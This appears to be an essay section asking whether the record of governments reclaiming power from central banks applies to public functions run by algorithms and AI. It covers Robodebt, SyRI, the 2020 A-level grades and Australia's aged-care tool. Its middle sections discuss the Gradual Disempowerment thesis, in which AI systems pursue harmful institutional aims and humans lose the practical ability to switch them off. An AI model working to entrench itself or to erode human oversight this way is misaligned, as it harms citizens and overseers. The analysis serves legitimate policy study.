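British law gives ministers more control over rescues than American law does, while leaving ordinary interest rate decisions to the central bank. The American Treasury Secretary can block an emergency lending programme but cannot order one. In Britain, the Financial Services Act 2012 put the Bank of England in charge of supervising banks and required it to warn the Treasury when there is a material risk that public money will be needed. If there is a serious threat to financial stability, the Act then lets the Treasury order the Bank to lend, even to a single firm. Under a crisis agreement between the two institutions, the Bank lends as the Treasury's agent and the Treasury covers the losses, so voters can see more easily who is responsible.

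The British override power for monetary policy is much narrower. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can give orders on interest rates only in "extreme economic circumstances". An order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. The government can change the Bank's inflation target without this power, because the finance minister sets the target in a letter at least once a year. Britain has thus followed Debelle and Fischer's advice fairly closely, and a government can openly change the goal while leaving the Bank in control of interest rates.

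Australia debated whether an unused power to override its central bank does any harm. Under the Reserve Bank Act 1959, if the treasurer (the finance minister) and the central bank cannot agree on policy, the government can decide it by formal order. The government must then accept responsibility for the policy and give Parliament its reasons and the central bank's objections. No government has ever used this power. In 2023 an independent review recommended that Parliament abolish it, and the government introduced a bill to do so. Critics, including the former treasurer Peter Costello, argued that elected officials should keep the last word. In 2024 Parliament passed a reform that created a separate board for monetary policy but kept the override power.

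Critics of abolition had a reasonable case. Under Romelli's rules, a procedure of this kind scores only 0.2 out of 1 on who wins a conflict, yet Australian treasurers have let the central bank set rates for decades. A minister who must publish the central bank's objections has a good reason not to overrule it, which is how Lohmann thought such a power should work. Supporters of abolition could reply that the threat of an override may affect decisions even if nobody carries it out, as Shinzo Abe's threat to change the central bank law did in Japan. But abolishing an override would not stop a government with a majority from changing the law.

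The European Central Bank has the strongest legal protection of the three. A European Union treaty makes price stability its primary goal and forbids it to take instructions from governments. Changing that goal would require every member state to ratify an amendment, so one government alone cannot do what New Zealand's Parliament did in nineteen days. Romelli notes that European leaders still complained about the rapid rate increases of 2022, and Sanna Marin, then Finland's prime minister, shared a post attacking central banks for driving economies into recession to protect their credibility.

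The treaty also does not define price stability, so the European Central Bank chose its own inflation target. The target was "below, but close to, 2 percent" until 2021 and has been 2 percent since. In Britain an elected minister makes that choice. The European Central Bank therefore has considerable goal independence as well as control of its instruments. If voters in the euro area came to want 3 percent, their governments could appoint more sympathetic people as terms expired, but those people would still have to persuade the rest of the Governing Council, which also includes the central bank governor of each member country.

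## Whether the record applies to public functions run by AI systems

Governments now use software to decide how much home care an older person gets and whom to investigate for fraud. In law, a legislature can take such a task back more easily than it can take interest rates back from a central bank, because software has no fixed term of office and no right to a hearing. In practice it may be harder, because someone has to do the work afterwards and critics struggle to challenge decisions that nobody can explain to them. Some AI researchers fear that this difficulty will grow until governments can no longer take anything back.

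### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. But these institutions also depend on human work, and that dependence may matter more than it seems, because nobody has ever seen a society without human work.

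If AI systems did most of the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. Strikes would lose their force, and an institution could neglect people without collapsing. AI systems might also pursue the harmful aims that institutions already reward, and do so more effectively than human staff. The damage could then spread between institutions, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws in their favour. In the final step, people can no longer control resources or influence decisions, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

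Governments today need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks. States that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. If taxes came mostly from AI companies, a government would likewise have less reason to educate people or listen to them. If machines did the policing, there would be no officers to refuse a cruel order. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and even on what existing law meant.

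All of this could happen without anyone planning it. Governments would adopt AI because it is cheaper and faster, and because rival states are doing the same. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more burdensome a safeguard is, the more a company or government gains by getting around it.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that power is much more likely to end up with a few people than with no one. Its author describes the post as very rough. It argues that people would still own capital after wages disappeared and could tax whatever AI systems earned. Ministers and company heads would keep their formal powers and could ask truthful AI systems to warn them of trouble. The post adds that handing decisions to AI could even be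 good if the systems were aligned, meaning that they did what people wanted, because human officials are often selfish or incompetent. Since the change would be gradual, it argues, people could respond as problems appeared.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but if only a few ministers and company owners keep control, a parliament that represents the public still cannot take a function back. Ministries and companies also deploy most AI systems, and a system that does what a ministry wants can still treat citizens badly.

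Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice harm, organise and fight back, he argues, so the path could branch or reverse. The history of central banks supports him, since angry voters and politicians repeatedly forced changes on institutions with strong legal protection. But those politicians could always find another economist to run the central bank. Opposition to an AI system may achieve less if nobody else can do its job.

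Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), questioned whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. But they lost it to other people, many of whom later gained the vote, so the example is weak evidence about a state that no longer needs its citizens. Other researchers would leave the problem to future aligned AI systems, which *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* lists among the ways people avoid the argument. Waiting is risky for public services because governments are deciding now which human skills to keep, and they may need years to rebuild the ones they let go.

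### What governments delegate now

Central banks have so far delegated little to AI. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 60 jurisdictions from late 2024. About 88 percent of respondents used generative AI, mostly to write text and code, but few applications had gone beyond the pilot stage. Respondents expected larger effects on cyber security, statistics and research than on monetary policy.

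Central banks were similarly cautious in a later survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a research group. More than 60 percent said AI did not yet support their core operations, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*, and one participant said that "decisions must remain with people". The group behind the survey included only ten central banks, according to NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* (2025). But use is growing quickly. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments rated the effect of AI on their work at three out of five, almost 50 percent higher than in 2023.

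The rest of government looks much the same. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* examined 200 uses in eleven functions of government and found that most were in public services and internal operations, and fewer in policymaking. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that many were still experiments or pilots.

However, simple software already makes some decisions that change people's lives. Since November 2025, an Australian program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much public money older people receive for care at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then sets the funding level, and another sets the person's place in the queue. The eight levels range from A$10,731 to about A$78,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm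 is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A mistake of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

Assessors cannot change the software's result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. The government removed their power to do so, against expert advice, because it wanted consistent decisions across the country. On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about the federal government, called the administration of the system unreasonable. He said the health department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Anderson recommended changing the law so that assessors could override the software. He did not test whether its results were clinically accurate, as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026)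 points out, so nobody yet knows how often an override would be justified.

The government promised an independent review for the first half of 2027. It expects to open a review route for exceptional cases in January, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). A Senate committee also called for a human override in November, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

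Officials who are allowed to depart from a program's recommendation do so at very different rates. Polish job centres used a scoring program from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Clerks changed the assigned group in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that child-protection workers disagreed with a risk score about a third of the time. These programs are old, and comparable figures for newer AI systems are scarce.

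Officials may rarely override software because it is usually right, so a low override rate does not prove that they follow it blindly. In Dutch experiments reported in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021), people trusted an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, though, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. An interview study summarised in The Living Library's *From satisficing to artificing* found that public servants rarely defer to such tools outright. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, algorithmic support helped workers make sense of new information about families. Officials can apparently use software and still exercise their own judgement, but they need time and permission to disagree with it.

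Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, reject a result and stop the system. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed it. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act is aimed at systems that infer how to produce their results, so a program that only carries out rules written by people, such as a European copy of the Australian care algorithm, may fall outside it.

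### Three systems that governments withdrew

Governments have already abandoned automated systems under pressure, sometimes very quickly. The three best-known cases involved simple programs, far weaker than current AI.

| System | Start | Who forced the withdrawal | End | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | National use from 2016 | Welfare recipients, in court | November 2019 | Staff checks using payslips and other evidence |
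| SyRI, Netherlands | Legal basis from 2014 | Rights groups and a trade union, in court | February 2020 | No direct successor; later a wider law on data sharing |
| A-level grades, England | 13 August 2020 | Students, parents, schools and members of Parliament | 17 August 2020 | Teachers' grades, unless the formula's grade was higher |

Robodebt compared the income people reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The program averaged her income over all 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, although she had correctly reported earning nothing. It then calculated a debt, which she had to disprove. Bill Shorten, later the minister for government services, said the scheme had automated everything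 from matching data to issuing the debt notice, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*.

People complained from the start, but each had received a separate letter and many assumed the mistake was theirs. The government gave up the method only when Deanna Amato, a benefit recipient with legal aid lawyers, sued, and it conceded that her debt was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, condemned the scheme in 2023.

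The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) in poorer neighbourhoods to flag people who might be committing fraud. The system combined records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing, and the government kept its risk model secret. Rights groups sued in 2018, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal, but it kept the general approach, and parliament later passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

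After the pandemic cancelled exams in 2020, England's exam regulator used a formula to calculate grades, mainly from each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their students. A brilliant student could hardly get a top grade at a school where nobody had recently earned one. About 39 percent of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had proposed. England dropped the formula after four days. Scotland had already dropped a similar method a week after publishing its results.

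The complexity of the programs explains little of the difference between four days and more than three years. English students all received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with the grades their teachers expected, which were ready to use instead. Robodebt's victims were scattered and poor, and most people flagged by SyRI did not know it. All three systems could be replaced because people had recently done the work themselves, which may not be the case after an AI system has run a service for twenty years.

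Withdrawing a system also did not stop governments from repeating some of their mistakes. In July 2021, after protests, Australia abandoned a plan to set disability budgets by sorting people into 400 "personas", but four years later it introduced the elderly care algorithm without an override. The health department had not adopted the Robodebt commission's recommendations on transparency in automated decisions, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian report.

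### How AI changes the means of taking power back

Legal authority is the easiest part of changing a public function run by an AI system. British ministers dropped a grading formula without a new statute, whereas President Trump spent more than a year trying to remove one Federal Reserve governor. An algorithm has power only because officials or a law give effect to its results. The Australian case is a partial exception, because the rules there require assessors to follow the software's results and the ombudsman wants Parliament to change those rules. But Parliament would be overruling a department rather than an independent institution.

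A central bank's goal is a sentence or two that Parliament can rewrite, as New Zealand's did in nineteen days. The real goal of a benefits algorithm may lie in hundreds of scores and thresholds, which makes it easier to change for the officials who control those settings and harder for everyone else. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025), a study of American home-care programmes, found that states could tighten eligibility by adjusting an algorithm, without the public consultation that a change in written rules requires. Consultants in Nebraska offered to adjust one so that fewer current recipients would qualify. Systems that learn from data derive their aims partly from past decisions, so a legislature could change the law's purpose and still have to retrain and test the system before anything changed for citizens.

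Software could in principle be easier to inspect than a committee of central bankers. It can record every input and result, and auditors can rerun a case with one answer changed. Governments have often wasted this advantage. The Dutch court could not check SyRI's model, and Australia published some of the care algorithm's rules only in October 2026, eleven months after the algorithm came into use. Osman and colleagues found that commercial secrecy kept people from seeing the American algorithms that affected them. Governments could solve most of the problem with programs like these by publishing the rules. Publishing the code of a modern AI system would explain much less, because the system's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. The available evidence suggests that AI makes scrutiny harder, though partly because governments choose secrecy.

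When Japan's government wanted a different monetary policy, it found a new governor who changed course within weeks. A government that loses faith in an AI system can also hire another supplier, perhaps faster, but that only replaces one system with another. To give the work back to people, it needs people who can still do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect training to decline even before machines take over a job, since few people will learn a skill they expect to become useless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can then keep the legal right to switch a system off but be unable to exercise it, because it has no workable alternative. Backup systems and retained staff reduce this risk. The argument is convincing, but the three withdrawals do not test it, because those governments still had the people they needed.

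The Treasury Secretary could block the Federal Reserve's emergency lending in 2020 because there were only a few programmes to consider. No minister can review every decision about the roughly 1.1 million Australians who use home support, so the veto has to pass to front-line staff, who must be able to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several conditions for real oversight. Staff must know that they may override the system, have enough training and information to spot errors, and face no harm to their careers for working more slowly. Australian assessors cannot meet the first condition because the law does not let them override the software. Yet the department blamed them when the software gave inappropriate results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. A single veto is therefore harder to use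 here than in central banking, although a law that restored the override could fix much of the problem.

Withdrawal also harms different people. A government that threatens its central bank may have to pay more to borrow, as ministers in Japan had reason to fear when bond yields rose in 2026. If a government switches off a benefits system, the first to suffer are the people waiting for help. About 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Slower decisions would lengthen that queue. A minister can cite this risk sincerely or as an excuse to keep a flawed system. Investors have little reason to object when software underpays pensioners, so the pressure has to come from public anger and lawsuits, which can take a long time to work, as they did with Robodebt.

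### Why central banks may be a misleading guide

The strongest objection to the comparison is that politicians regained influence over central banks mostly by pressuring individual officials. A handful of officials set interest rates, and legislators can summon them, newspapers can embarrass them and governments can replace them when their terms end. Shinzo Abe's threat to rewrite the law worked in 2013 because Masaaki Shirakawa understood it and worried about what a new law would do to the Bank of Japan. A program that calculates care budgets would not respond to such a threat. If the record mainly shows how human experts respond to pressure, it may reveal very little about systems that have no careers or reputations.

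Monetary policy is also unusually easy to judge from outside. Interest rates and inflation figures are public, so politicians can tell within a year or two whether the central bank is missing its goal. An AI system may make a million decisions, most of them reasonable, and still treat one small group badly for years before anyone notices the pattern.

Governments also delegate to central banks and to software for different reasons. They made central banks independent partly to keep themselves from breaking promises about inflation, so taking power back can itself raise expected inflation. They adopt software mainly to save money or to treat similar cases alike, and giving it up usually breaks no such promise. The care algorithm is closer to central banking than most software is, because its designers removed assessors' discretion on purpose. If assessors could raise a person's budget, families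 and care providers would press them to. This version of Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules is partly convincing. But inflation targets allow for shocks, and a rule about frail people with several illnesses needs exceptions at least as much.

The central bank record applies better to AI systems that people still run. A department head chooses the software, a supplier maintains it, and a minister answers for both. Parliament can question these people and replace some of them, much as it can with central bankers. The record is therefore a reasonable guide to how such officials will behave, including their tendency to defend secrecy and spread blame. It becomes a poor guide if the officials can no longer explain the system or do without it.

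Scale is a more serious problem for the comparison. Every government that confronted its central bank still had a finance ministry, courts and a tax office staffed by people, and could use their expertise to challenge the bank's. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that has handed over most of these functions to AI at once. A minister who doubted one AI system might then have only other AI systems to ask. The history of central banking contains no similar case, because no government has ever delegated so much.
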